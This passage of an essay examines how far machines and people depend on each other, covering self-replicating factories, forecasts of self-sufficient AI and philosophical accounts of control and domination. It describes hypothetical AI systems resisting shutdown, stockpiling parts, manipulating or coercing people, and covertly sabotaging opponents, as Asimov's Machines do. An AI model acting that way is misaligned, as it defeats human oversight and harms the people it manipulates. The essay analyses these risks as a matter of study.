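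There is even less evidence for food. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, include agriculture among their three case studies, but they interviewed only two people for each and say that the cases don't show how common anything is. Official records may also miss some AI use, because a list of approved systems wouldn't include "shadow AI". Thapa and colleagues describe this as AI that staff use without approval, for example when an engineer asks a public chatbot about a fault.

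Baldwin's test measures dependence on AI by how much a service would lose without it, so even a full count of AI systems would not be enough to show it. An operator who loses an assistant can go back to the manuals, and one who loses a forecast can use an older method. Even a perfect forecast doesn't guarantee supply. ERCOT expected demand to peak at 70,327 MW on the evening of 14 February 2021, and the actual peak was within 1 per cent of that. A few hours later the grid nearly collapsed because the power stations froze.

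The loss could be much greater if AI took over work that has to happen in seconds, such as controlling voltage. Operators would be too slow to step in, just as they were too slow to connect Spain's reactors in time. A conventional controller could take over if the company had kept one ready and set it properly. Thapa and colleagues recommend something similar for any AI in infrastructure, with limits on what it may do and a safe fallback for when it fails. A city with such a fallback could let AI run much of its grid without depending on it very much, but losing a single critical AI controller that had no fallback could matter more than losing a hundred assistants.

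## How much do machines depend on people?

A water pump can serve a town for years, provided that people look after it. It needs five things from them:

1. *Power or fuel.* Somebody has to keep the electricity on or bring the diesel.
2. *Operating decisions.* Somebody decides how much water to pump and what to do when an alarm sounds.
3. *Repair.* Seals leak and bearings wear out.
4. *Spare parts.* The repairer needs new bearings, which somebody else makes.
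5. *Replacement.* Eventually the whole pump wears out and a factory has to make another.

How long a machine can run without people depends on the machine and on what people stop supplying. A pump stops at once if it loses power, but it may run for decades after the factory that makes new pumps closes. Butler's steam engine would have needed its stoker within the hour, while some modern machines can run for years without a visit.

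### Running unattended

Power stations vary in how much they depend on people. Many small hydroelectric stations run with nobody on site, because the river supplies the energy and operators elsewhere can open and close the gates. A coal-fired station may have a month or more of coal in its yard, but it needs people to keep the coal moving and clear the ash. A nuclear reactor usually runs for 18 to 24 months on one load of fuel, yet US rules require a licensed operator at the controls the whole time. A grid is harder to leave unattended than a single station. Its automatic devices would keep it balanced for a while, but without operators to start more stations, it might last only until demand next rose above what the running stations could produce.

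Wisconsin lets water treatment plants run unattended for part of the day. The Wisconsin Administrative Code requires alarms for flooding, intrusion, power failure and faults in the chemical feed. An operator must visit every day, others must be on standby, and people must be able to override every function by hand. So the regulators trust a plant to run alone for about a day. It could probably run longer before the water became unsafe, but the rule doesn't specify how much longer.

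Data centres can run for years without anyone inside. In spring 2018, Microsoft lowered a sealed one 117 feet (36 metres) to the seabed off Orkney in Scotland and left it there until July 2020. Eight of its 855 servers failed, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's deep sea experiment just revealed some very shocking server data*. Microsoft's *Project Natick* gives the failure rate as one-eighth of that in a comparison group on land, which implies that about 7.5 per cent of the servers on land failed. Microsoft suspected that people caused some of the failures on land, since they bump and jostle equipment when they replace broken parts. But the capsule also kept out damp and changes of temperature, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from keeping people away.

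Microsoft's undersea data centre got its electricity from outside, and Microsoft's staff monitored it throughout, so TechRadar is too generous in calling it self-sustaining. Its two-year run was also too short to show what happens when hundreds of servers wear out together. Microsoft has since ended the project, according to Xataka On's *Microsoft’s Undersea Data Center Has Been a Success*.

Nobody has touched the space probe Voyager 1 since it left Earth in 1977, and it was still sending back data more than 47 years later. It runs on decaying plutonium and needs no deliveries, but its power supply shrinks every year, and engineers have switched off one instrument after another to save power. In November 2023 its data became unreadable. Engineers traced the fault to a damaged memory chip and spent months moving the affected software to other parts of the memory by radio, from 24 billion kilometres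 away. Without their repair, the probe would have kept sending unreadable data.

Each of these machines depended on something people had supplied, such as fuel or parts that had not yet worn out. To run indefinitely, machines would have to make their own replacements.

### A factory that builds itself

Nobody has built a factory on the Moon that can copy itself, but in 1980 a NASA team studied whether it could be done. Its report, *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), describes a 100-ton "seed" that would land, take a year to unpack, and then make 100 tons of its own materials every year. If each copy did the same, there would be 512 factories' worth of machinery after ten working years.

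*Closure* is the share of such a factory's needs that it can supply itself. The team distinguished matter closure (whether the factory can make all its own parts), energy closure (whether it can power the work) and information closure (whether it can direct the work). A factory that made every part but took its instructions from Earth would have full matter closure but partial information closure.

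Closure also depends on what a factory starts with. The NASA report describes a hypothetical row of robots in which the first is complete and each of the others lacks only a fuse. The first robot picks a fuse off a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour, which starts to work. In a sense the robot has copied itself, but someone else did nearly all the work. A present-day factory in which robots assemble robots from bought-in motors and chips is closer to this example than to the lunar factory, which would start from soil.

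Earlier studies of space manufacturing without self-copying concluded that 90 to 96 per cent matter closure was attainable. Engineers called the other 4 to 10 per cent "vitamin parts". These included microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which weigh little but are hard to make.

A factory with 95 per cent closure would still need 5 tons of parts from Earth for each 100-ton copy, and the copy wouldn't work without them. This dependence would grow as the factories multiplied. Going from one factory to 512 means building 511 copies, which would take 511 × 5 = 2,555 tons of shipments.

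### Why the last few per cent are hardest

If a factory can't make a part, its designers can add a machine that does, but that machine has parts too. Suppose the factory has 1,000 kinds of part, and that making each kind requires, on average, *m* new kinds. Those new kinds require more in turn, so the total is

1,000 × (1 + *m* + *m*² + …) = 1,000 ÷ (1 − *m*), if *m* is less than 1

With *m* = 0.5, the factory has 2,000 kinds of part, and with *m* = 0.9 it has 10,000. If *m* is 1 or more, the list of parts never ends. The NASA team thought a finite list was possible because Earth's industrial economy already makes all its own machines. But that economy includes people, and the team said nobody knew how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

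Raw materials cause a similar difficulty. The team calculated how many kilograms of lunar soil the factory would have to process for each kilogram of product, to get enough of a given element:

*R* = *O* ÷ (*E* × *I*)

Here *O* is the element's share of the product, *I* is its share of the soil, and *E* is the fraction the factory extracts, which the team took to be 0.93. Iron makes up 13.2 per cent of the soil. If half the product were iron, *R* would be 0.5 ÷ (0.93 × 0.132), or about 4 kg. Copper makes up 14.4 parts per million of the soil. If 1 per cent of the product were copper, *R* would be about 750 kg. These product shares are invented, but they show that a minor ingredient can require far more digging than the main one. A factory that extracts all its elements from the same soil must dig enough for the element with the highest *R*.

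The team worked out the soil needed for full closure using three different estimates of what the factory would contain.

| Assumed contents of the factory | Elements | Soil per kg of factory | Soil per 100-ton copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The materials US industry uses | 84 | 2,984 kg | 298,400 tons |
| An average mix of the non-fuel materials people use | 28 | 1,631 kg | 163,100 tons |
| The team's own design | 18 | 45 kg | 4,500 tons |

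In all three cases, 2 to 14 kg of soil per kilogram was enough for more than 90 per cent closure. Most of a copy would therefore take 200 to 1,400 tons of soil, but the rest could take hundreds of thousands. The team concluded that importing the last 5 to 10 per cent might be cheaper. Where full closure was essential, designers should use only a few common elements, as the team's own design does. These calculations cover only the supply of elements, and making a microchip from them takes many more steps.

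### From quartz to a working chip

The chips that run AI systems are probably the hardest vitamin parts of all. Making and powering them takes at least five stages:

1. *Silicon.* Miners dig quartz, furnace crews heat it with carbon to get silicon, and chemical plants purify the silicon to roughly one foreign atom in a billion.
2. *Wafers.* Another plant melts the silicon in a crucible made of very pure quartz, pulls out a single large crystal and slices it into thin discs.
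3. *Circuits.* A fabrication plant, or fab, builds up the circuits layer by layer. This takes hundreds of steps and about three months. For the finest layers, fabs depend on lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML.
4. *Packaging.* Other plants test the chips, join them to memory chips and mount them on boards.
5. *Power.* Builders put up a data centre, electricians connect it, and the staff of power stations and grids keep the electricity coming.

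Machines already handle the wafers in a chip fab, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee suspects that fabs have automated most of their routine tasks. He debated the matter with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra in an interview, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* Fabs still need people when something goes wrong. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know, for example, which settings a particular machine needs to prevent a particular fault. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people haven't written it down.

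Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the fabs, though he admits he doesn't know the industry well. In NASA's terms, the fabs would have lost information closure. Cotra replies that companies would profit from training AI on what these workers know, and that a sufficiently capable AI might relearn it from textbooks and trial and error.

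Mines and power lines need people with less unusual skills, but in many places. Somebody has to climb a telephone pole to replace a cable, or be at a certain mine in Chile to do the one job that the equipment there can't. Their interviewer, Clara Collier, pointed out that it is also hard to say where the chain ends, because the mines need lorries and the lorries need tyres. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain the AI systems that exist now. She would like somebody to map the whole chain and count the people in it.

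### When could machines manage alone?

In January 2026, Cotra proposed a test for what she calls a self-sufficient AI population. A population passes if its AI systems, with their robots, factories and power plants, could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. This amounts to full closure on Earth. She thinks it might happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 per cent.

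Cotra's main reason is that robots seem to be limited more by their control than by their bodies. Manufacturers already make thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of humanoid robots a year, though the robots aren't very useful yet. She expects robots' physical skills to improve as AI's language skills did, when training on a very broad range of text taught models to code, converse and write essays at about the same time. She also doubts that regulation or habit would delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years, because companies there already automate whatever they can.

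Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that a capable AI could do skilled physical work with clumsy hardware, because people have done so. They have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with simple split hooks. Binder also thinks robots would be cheap. A $30,000 robot that replaced labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of working around the clock.

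Binder then asks how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. He uses US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and finds that output could double about once a year, though the first doubling would take several years because the robots and the machine tools to build them are scarce. He gives no dates. His calculation starts once AI can do people's cognitive work, which might be in 2030 or 2050.

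Lee's longer estimate rests mainly on how slowly physical technology has spread. Six years before the interview, he wrote that delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere. These simple boxes on wheels worked well, but they still aren't everywhere. He thinks humanoid robots face bigger obstacles. A human hand has many touch sensors and can heal after a cut, while a robot whose elbow motor fails every week isn't worth buying. Even after a good prototype exists, he would expect producing the hundred million or billion robots needed to take 10 to 20 years. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* likewise says that making millions of perfect humanoid robots would take years, whereas a newly trained AI system can run as millions of copies straight away.

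The delivery robots may be a poor guide to chips. Lee himself says delivering lunches wasn't very profitable, while companies already want more AI chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make. He also concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned other machines for them, perhaps with bigger knobs. A rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots would convince him he was wrong.

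The objection to Cotra's estimate is that self-sufficiency requires every link in the supply chain to work, including those that nobody has much reason to automate. Lee expects specialised machines to do 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs, with a person doing the rest. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra says that removing people from any major sector of the economy would still cut its output by 100 per cent. Combine harvesters, for example, multiply what a farmer can produce but produce nothing without an operator. Cotra calls the point at which the loss first falls below 100 per cent "adequacy", and thinks AI research may be close to it. Adequacy in making the chips and power for AI is much further off, though she expects faster AI research to bring it closer.

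Binder argues that production could still grow quickly if machines left some tasks to people. If people had to do one task in 20, he says, workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. That seems right, but an economy 20 times larger would still stop if those workers stopped, just as the lunar factory would stop without its 5 tons of parts. The argument for fast growth is stronger than the argument for self-sufficiency.

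People's judgment may become unnecessary before their labour does. Forethought expects AI-directed human labour to come before fully autonomous robot factories, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says people would help build the first sophisticated general-purpose robots. Cotra and Lee discuss an extreme version, in which workers wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he hopes people wouldn't accept it. He estimates that machines would then still need tens of millions of people, but few of those people would have to understand the work.

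### What each side loses

So far, machines depend on people almost completely in the long run. People's dependence on machines is still more serious, because people can suffer when a machine stops. If the gas runs out, a boiler only stops working, but the residents lose heat they need to stay alive.

By Baldwin's measure, the town and its heating company would both lose something if they stopped dealing with each other. The boilers would lose nothing, because they have no goals and so can't be better or worse off. Any losses on the machines' side would fall on people. Frost might crack a boiler left unheated all winter, but its owner would have to pay for the repair, and the power station's staff could lose their wages.

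Neo says that people and machines need each other. Machines do need people to keep them running, but only people have a reason to fear a stoppage. A boiler needs gas, but like the town's pump, it wants nothing, so people can't bargain with it by threatening to cut off its gas. They control it with valves and switches instead. For the same reason, the boiler can't take advantage of having nothing to lose, which usually helps a negotiator by making it possible to walk away.

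This would change if a machine had goals that shutting it down would interfere with. Suppose a company gave a power grid's control program the goal of keeping the lights on for as many hours as possible over the next year, and the program could plan ahead. Every hour it was off would count against that goal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* explains that staying on could then become useful to such a system as a means to its goal, even if nobody had made survival a goal in itself. The program wouldn't need feelings for this to happen. The paper adds that the outcome depends on the system and its constraints, and that not every capable AI would seek power or resist intervention.

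The program would now have something to lose, so the people who supplied its electricity and spare parts would have some power over it. Like the weaker parties in Emerson's theory, it would also have a reason to reduce that power. It could do so by stockpiling parts or favouring plans that replaced the repair crews with robots. Everyone's safety would then depend partly on its degree of closure, or how far it could sustain itself without people. Cotra points out that AI systems that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would destroy themselves too.

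Machines' dependence on people gives people some protection, but not much. Cotra warns that AI systems might take over while people still did the essential physical work, or might manipulate or coerce some people into building what the systems lacked. The protection would also depend on how many people the systems needed. A system that relied on tens of millions of workers would need the cooperation of a large part of society, while one that relied on a thousand might find enough volunteers.

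The wording of the goal matters too. If the grid program's goal were to keep the lights on until its operators told it to stop, stopping on request would not conflict with that goal, and the program would lose no more by being shut off than the boiler would.

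## Can a machine be the one in control?

If being shut down would stop a grid program from achieving its goal, the program could pursue that goal by influencing the people who might switch it off. Philosophers disagree about who would then be in control. Some think people are always ultimately in control of a machine, some think nobody controls a system as large as a grid, and others think the program itself could be in control.

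### Machines as tools

In NHPR's *Is The Concern Artificial Intelligence — Or Autonomy?*, the American philosopher Alva Noë says that even the smartest computers are our tools and that any intentions they have are ours. A self-driving car may seem to intend to avoid an obstacle, but only because somebody designed it to do so. By contrast, even the most primitive organism seems to Noë to have interests of its own, such as light, food and survival.

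If Noë is right, anyone who appears to take orders from a machine is taking them from whoever designed or runs it. That describes a prepayment gas meter well. But Noë's "our", like Neo's "we", covers people who want different things. A family with no credit left wouldn't call the intentions behind the meter "ours", because they are the gas company's.

The British writer C. S. Lewis used this division in *The Abolition of Man* (1943) to argue that humanity's power over nature is really "a power exercised by some men over other men with Nature as its instrument". His examples were the aeroplane, the wireless and the contraceptive. Whoever makes or sells aeroplanes can refuse to supply them, and people who enjoy flying are also targets for bombs. Contraceptives give the living power over those who might be born later. Machinery can give them similar power, since the people who decided that all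 of Zion would rely on one engineering level decided it for everybody born there afterwards.

Lewis's claim is too broad. A family that installs a wood stove gains power over the cold without gaining any over the neighbours. He is more convincing about services that one party can withhold from another, or machinery that one generation builds and the next can't easily replace.

### Systems that nobody steers

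Lewis expected that even the most powerful people would end up without real control. He imagined a future elite, the Conditioners, who could shape human nature however they liked. They would have discarded every inherited value, leaving only their impulses to guide them. Those impulses would come from nature, so nature would control the Conditioners even after humanity had supposedly conquered it.

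A large system can escape everyone's control in a more ordinary way. In 1895 an electricity company in Tokyo bought German generators for its city that ran at 50 hertz, and soon afterwards one in Osaka bought American generators for its own that ran at 60. Other companies adopted their neighbours' frequency, and customers bought motors that ran on it, until eastern and western Japan had grids that couldn't connect directly, which nobody had chosen for the country as a whole. When the 2011 earthquake and tsunami shut down power stations in the east, the converters between the two grids could carry only about one gigawatt, so the west could send little help and Tokyo's utility had to cut power to districts in turn.

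Bales (2024) mentions in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* a possible future in which AI systems make the world so complex that people struggle to understand or shape it. He also allows that many AI systems, each with a modest goal, could together take influence away from people even if none of them was trying to.

The best argument that nobody controls such a system is that control needs a goal, and a system built from many separate choices may have no goal as a whole. Each Japanese company could hold its own frequency steady, but nobody aimed to divide the country. For the same reason, the divided grid didn't control the Japanese. It had no goal and only limited what they could do, as a mountain range might. The history of the two frequencies doesn't require technology to have a direction of its own, though some of the theorists Winner examined would say it has one. People can also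 change arrangements they never chose. Japan has since roughly doubled the capacity of the converters, though the work was slow and expensive.

### Asimov's Machines

A machine with a goal for the whole system would be different. Isaac Asimov imagined several in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the last story in his collection *I, Robot*. In 2052, supercomputers called the Machines run the world economy and, according to Deseret News (2026), have eliminated famine and unemployment. People trust them because of the Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm.

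Then small faults appear. LitCharts' *I, Robot* lists a Mexican canal two months behind schedule, a shortfall at the Almadén mercury mines, and lay-offs at a hydroponics plant. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, can't find out why. Neither can the manufacturer's head of research, because earlier computers helped build the Machines and, according to Shmoop's *I, Robot "The Evitable Conflict" Summary*, no purely human check is possible. When Byerley asks the Machines, they answer that the matter "admits of no explanation".

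Byerley finds that the people affected have links to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines, and he suspects its members of ignoring instructions. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology, tells him that disobedience couldn't cause the faults, because the result of each disobedient act becomes part of the Machine's data and the Machine allows for that manager's disobedience the next time. She concludes that the Machines are causing the faults deliberately. With each fault, an opponent loses some influence or a job, and there is little other harm. The Machines have extended the First Law from individual human beings to humanity, and they protect themselves because they judge that humanity needs them. They keep this secret because people would be angry and resist.

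If Calvin is right, the Machines control people the way a thermostat controls a room. They have a goal, information about results, a model of how managers behave, and many possible responses. Suppose a Machine's misleading instructions raise the chance that a mining company replaces its director this year from 5 to 90 per cent. By Dahl's measure, the Machine has as much power here as the broken boiler that kept somebody at home. Unlike the boiler, the Machine is aiming at a result, the director's removal, and would try something else if the company kept him.

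Noë could reply that the goal is still ours, since people wrote the First Law. But the Law they wrote protects each human being, while the Machines' version permits small harms to a few people for the good of everyone. No designer chose that version, and Byerley can't change it. In Ashby's terms, the regulator has begun to set its own target, which is the controller's job.

In Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict," Byerley is horrified that humanity has lost its say in its future. Calvin answers that it never had one, because its future always depended on economic forces and the struggle for resources. Her answer is less comforting than she intends. People who learn to predict a bad harvest can prepare for it, but the Machines can predict people's preparations and plan around them.

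Asimov's story is fiction, and he gave the Machines a nearly perfect grasp of the economy. The story makes it plausible that a machine could control people without using force, but it gives no reason to expect such a machine soon.

### Does a controller need a mind?

Calvin's explanation would hold equally well if the Machines felt nothing. Suppose an electricity company sets a program to keep a town's demand below 10 MW on winter evenings. When demand reaches 11 MW, the program raises the price, and when demand falls to 9 MW, it lowers the price. After a month, the program's records show that raising the price at five o'clock leads more families to delay cooking than raising it at six. The program is regulating what people do, and hardly anyone would think it conscious.

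The program pursues a goal, which means that it adjusts what it does as circumstances change to bring about a certain result. Having an intention involves more than that. The American philosopher Michael Bratman describes an intention as a commitment to a plan, which then constrains one's other plans. Someone who intends to travel on Thursday stops considering invitations for that day. A program that settled on Monday to save its batteries for Thursday, and planned the rest of its week around this, would at least behave as though it had an intention. Having experiences, as a family does when they feel cold, is different again, and their boiler presumably has none.

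Of these, control requires only the pursuit of a goal, along with good enough information and responses. Bales discusses an objection, based on the work of the philosopher John Haugeland, that nothing can have goals unless it "gives a damn", which would require a body and a place in a social world. Bales thinks that future systems might meet this condition, and that even a thinner kind of goal may be enough to cause concern. The thinner kind is enough for the pricing program, since families put off cooking whether or not the program cares about demand.

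Still, the electricity company controls the town's demand, because it chose the figure of 10 MW and can change it tomorrow, while the program only regulates demand. The program would become more than a regulator if nobody could change its goal, and this too could happen without the program having a mind. For example, if the company went bankrupt and nobody else had the password, the program might keep holding the town to 10 MW until somebody disconnected it. It would be odd to say that the company was still in control during that time.

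Intentions make a controller harder to deal with. A program that only reacts to demand treats a protest as another change in demand, while one that plans could prepare for the protest, as Asimov's Machines prepare for the Society for Humanity.

### The people who hold the switch

Today, somebody can usually change a machine's goal or stop it, but that may not be the person using it. In spring 2022, Russian soldiers took tractors, combine harvesters and other equipment worth almost $5 million from a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. CNN, citing an unnamed local source, reported that some of the machines travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya. When the thieves tried to use the machines, they found that somebody had locked them remotely.

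A lock that works on a stolen harvester would also work on one that a farmer has paid for, and a farmer with ripe wheat can't wait long for it to be unlocked. He controls the harvester by Dennett's definition, because he can put it into any state he wants, but someone he has never met may be able to end that control remotely.

In *Essay on Extraterrestrial Liberty* (2008), the astrobiologist Charles Cockell raises a similar worry about air. He argues that settlements on the Moon or Mars would be prone to tyranny because residents couldn't gather their own oxygen or leave, so whoever produced it could threaten anyone who disobeyed. The tyranny might begin as a safety measure. One careless person at an airlock could kill everyone, which gives the authorities a respectable reason to watch people closely and insist on obedience.

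People might not believe a threat to cut off everybody's air, since the supplier would lose its whole workforce. Separate valves would make the threat easier to believe. In a settlement of 1,000 people spread evenly over 20 domes, closing one valve would endanger 50 people and frighten the other 950. Being able to stop a service for only some people is therefore more useful to a tyrant than being able to stop it for everyone.

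Cockell recommends spreading oxygen production among many producers, which amounts to Emerson's advice to find new sources. Engineers would want spare air plants anyway in case one failed, but the spares would protect against tyranny only if different people ran them. No such settlement exists yet, and a real supplier might need the residents' labour badly enough to treat them well, but they would still be relying on its good behaviour.

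### Power that nobody uses

Philip Pettit, an Irish philosopher, thinks that relying on somebody's good behaviour in this way is already a loss of freedom. In his account, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if the party can do it at will, without having to consider the interests and opinions of the people affected. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) repeats Pettit's example of a horse whose rider lets the reins hang loose. The horse goes where it likes, but only as long as the rider allows it.

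A heating company that can disconnect any home whenever it chooses dominates the residents, even if it has never disconnected anyone. If the law allows disconnection only for unpaid bills, and only after a hearing where the family can argue its case, the company can still interfere, but no longer at will. Pettit also offers an "eyeball test", under which people are free of domination if they can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. A tenant who laughs at the landlord's jokes because the landlord controls the boiler does not pass this test.

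Pettit takes domination to require an ability to interfere intentionally, so a pump that might break at any moment doesn't dominate anybody. Domination therefore requires more of a machine than control does. The electricity company that owns the pricing program might dominate the town, but it's doubtful that the program could.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's theory to a machine that clearly would have intentions, an AI far more intelligent than people. He starts from a remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who said in 1970 that if people were lucky such computers might keep them as pets. Many writers on the subject hope to make the AI friendly. Sparrow argues that this would not make people free:

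1. A superintelligent AI could interfere in people's choices whenever it wanted to.
2. People couldn't stop it, because it could outwit any attempt to limit its power.
3. Power that people can't check is arbitrary, however kindly its holder uses it.
4. So the AI would dominate people even if it were friendly.

One possible reply is that a friendly AI would ask people what they wanted and then do it, like a civil service carrying out a parliament's decisions. Sparrow accepts that a machine can serve people in this way, but he says that a government must be "hostage to reason", meaning that it has to justify itself to its citizens and that they can remove it if it fails to convince them. An AI that nobody could remove would listen to people only because it chose to.

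Another reply is that designers might guarantee that the AI would never want to harm people. Sparrow answers that it could still harm them if it wanted to, so they would be at its mercy. Only an AI that *could not* act against people's interests would leave them free. He doubts that anyone could build one. He adds that making its motives permanent would also make permanent any mistake it had made about people's interests.

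His argument depends mostly on its second step, which he takes, undefended, from the literature he is criticising. He also acknowledges that many computer scientists find the whole discussion silly. But most of the argument would apply to a less impressive machine, as long as nobody could check it. Byerley can't check the Machines, although they are as considerate as any government could be.

Some people hold that unused power takes no freedom away, because a person is free as long as nobody actually prevents her from doing what she wants. The British philosopher Thomas Simpson gives a strong argument for this view. A large enough group of neighbours could always gang up on anybody, so if unused power were enough to destroy freedom, nobody would ever have been free. Pettit's defenders can answer that neighbours are not a party with power over anyone until they organise. Simpson's argument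 is therefore weaker when applied to a supplier that controls the air valve, because the supplier already has that power.

Even someone who rejects Pettit's theory has reason to worry about that valve. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that the supplier will cut off the air for the whole settlement of 1,000 people. That averages one death a year (1,000 × 0.001), although in most years nothing will happen. A sceptic would call this danger rather than unfreedom, but would want the same second supplier. The two views differ more clearly over lesser services. If a company could switch off a family's garden lights at will but never did, Pettit would still object, while the sceptic would reasonably ask what the family had lost.

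Luck concedes that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but doubts that this would be so bad. He points out that Sparrow's argument would also give people a reason to hope that God doesn't exist, since God could interfere with anybody and nobody could remove him. He then imagines a future in which a rich and decadent humanity decides to wipe out every alien civilisation that might threaten it, but its AI steps in. That future seems better than one in which the AI can't interfere. Parents dominate their children too, and Luck cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that raising children without any domination would deprive them of things that matter more. He concludes that people should want as much freedom as they can have while a good agent can still stop them when that is right.

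Neither example fully supports Luck's conclusion. The AI in his story protects third parties from an atrocity, which is a much better reason to interfere with people than improving their own lives. Parental control is temporary, because children grow up and most parents want them to. Luck himself isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent. His argument is also about whether domination is bad, so it doesn't challenge Sparrow's answer to "who controls whom".

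### Three ways to lose power

Bales divides the losses that people might suffer from powerful AI into three kinds. *Domination* is being under another's illegitimate power. A basketball coach's power over a team that has agreed to it is legitimate, so it doesn't disempower the players. *Incapacitation* is losing the ability to build a good daily life, with food, shelter and friends. *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilisation. Bales writes only about AI, but his terms are useful for other cases too.

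| Case | Domination | Incapacitation | Disenfranchisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A town's only pump fails | No, because the pump intends nothing | Yes, until somebody repairs it | No |
| One company supplies a settlement's air and has never threatened anybody | Yes, on Pettit's view | No | No, because people still make the decisions |
| Asimov's Machines | Yes | No, except for a few opponents | Yes |

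People can therefore lose their influence over civilisation even to an AI that cares about human flourishing. Bales assumes that the AI has no such concern, but Asimov's Machines have a great deal, and people lose their influence because of it.

Bales also argues that AI systems could gain power without people losing it. Power over people requires someone to be subject to it, but the power to do things can grow without anyone being worse off. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, gains money and influence, and the patients gain too. So an AI system that could do a great deal would not necessarily have power over people, though it might seek some, because controlling people would let it use their labour and stop them from switching it off.

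How much power an AI system would seek depends partly on its goal. A program asked for advice on one share purchase in the next minute has little use for control over society. But a program told to make as much money as possible, for ever, might treat even slight human interference as a threat. Bales thinks it is an open question whether AI systems will develop such broad goals, and he guesses that they won't seek power insatiably.

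A system that needs people has a reason to direct their work, and one that people can still damage has a reason to guard against them. A system that neither needs people nor is threatened by them would have little reason to control them, but also less reason to avoid harming them. Between these extremes, Bales sees a range in which a system is strong enough to control people and weak enough to gain from it, though he admits that this range may not exist. Even within it, trade may work better than force, because people who lose a war to a machine would resent keeping it running and might retaliate with whatever AI they still controlled.

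### Hegel's master and his bondsman

Sixty-five years before Butler wrote of the servant gliding into the master, the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel described a similar reversal in *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807). Two self-conscious beings meet. Each is certain of its own independence but needs the other to acknowledge it, which Hegel calls recognition. They fight, and each risks its life to show that it values its independence more than survival. If one died, the survivor would have no one to recognise it. So one gives in to save its life and becomes the bondsman, a servant who isn't free to leave, while the other becomes the master.

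The bondsman now works for the master, struggling with things that the master simply enjoys. But the recognition the master fought for is worth little, because it comes from someone he doesn't regard as an equal. Hegel describes it as "one-sided and unequal". The master's position also depends on the work of someone he looks down on.

Fear of death, meanwhile, has shaken the bondsman out of his attachment to everything he took for granted. He has to hold back his own desires to work, and the things he makes last, while what the master enjoys is soon gone. He comes to see himself in those things as independent, with a mind of his own. Hegel insists that this requires both the fear and the work.

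Scholars dispute whether Hegel's passage on the master and bondsman is about society at all. According to a Cambridge University Press blog post, some read the two figures as reason and the supposedly inferior faculties within a single self. Applying the passage to machines is therefore a somewhat loose use of it.

In *The Tragedy of the Master* (2015), the Belgian philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argues that the main problem is that people remain the masters of robots, rather than that robots will enslave them, as people have long feared. He thinks automation threatens to make people vulnerable, alienated and automated masters. They are vulnerable because they depend on the machines, and alienated because machines come between them and the natural world they used to work on. One could object that somebody still has to look after the machines. Coeckelbergh answers that repairing a machine is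 work in the relevant sense, because it takes practical know-how, but watching a screen isn't.

Forster's Vashti fits this description closely, and Hamann fits it fairly well.

Hegel's argument depends on the bondsman having a mind, and a pump has none. It can't recognise anybody, so its owner doesn't feel cheated by the lack of recognition. It has never feared death, it learns nothing from moving water, and it will not discover its independence. Without a second mind, there is no fight, no disappointing recognition and no liberation of the bondsman. It remains true and important that people who leave work to others become dependent and forget how to do it, but this gives no reason to expect the pump to become the master.

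The philosopher Nolen Gertz has tried to keep more of Hegel. As Juchniewicz (2024) explains in *Towards (Unilateral) Recognition of “the Technological Other”*, Gertz suggests that the other party need only *appear* conscious, because the encounter is mainly about finding out who one is. The evidence comes from American soldiers in Iraq who, according to *The Master/iSlave Dialectic*, named their bomb-disposal robots, protected them and even risked their lives to save them. Juchniewicz argues that recognition can be one-way, with people recognising a machine that is unaware of it.

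The soldiers' attachment was real, but it does not save the argument about masters, because the soldiers felt attached to machines, whereas Hegel's master wants to receive recognition. A machine that appeared to admire its owner might please him, but he would have only the appearance of recognition, and much of his pleasure would depend on not thinking about that.

The argument works better if the bondsman is a person. In an automated city, engineers shape and repair things, and they gain the know-how that everyone else has lost. They can also give or refuse recognition, and if the council treats them as equipment, its authority over them will be worth about as little as the master's. Coeckelbergh reaches a similar conclusion. He comes to question the language of masters and slaves for machines, but thinks it draws attention to relations between people, including who has power and who loses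 a job.

### What people would owe a machine with a mind

If a machine did have a mind, Hegel's argument would apply to it more fully, and people would have some moral obligations to it. Those obligations would depend on what kind of mind it had. Most philosophers think that only a being that can have experiences can be wronged, though some think that having desires is enough. A program that only pursues a goal, as the pricing program does, probably has no more moral claim on anybody than a thermostat has.

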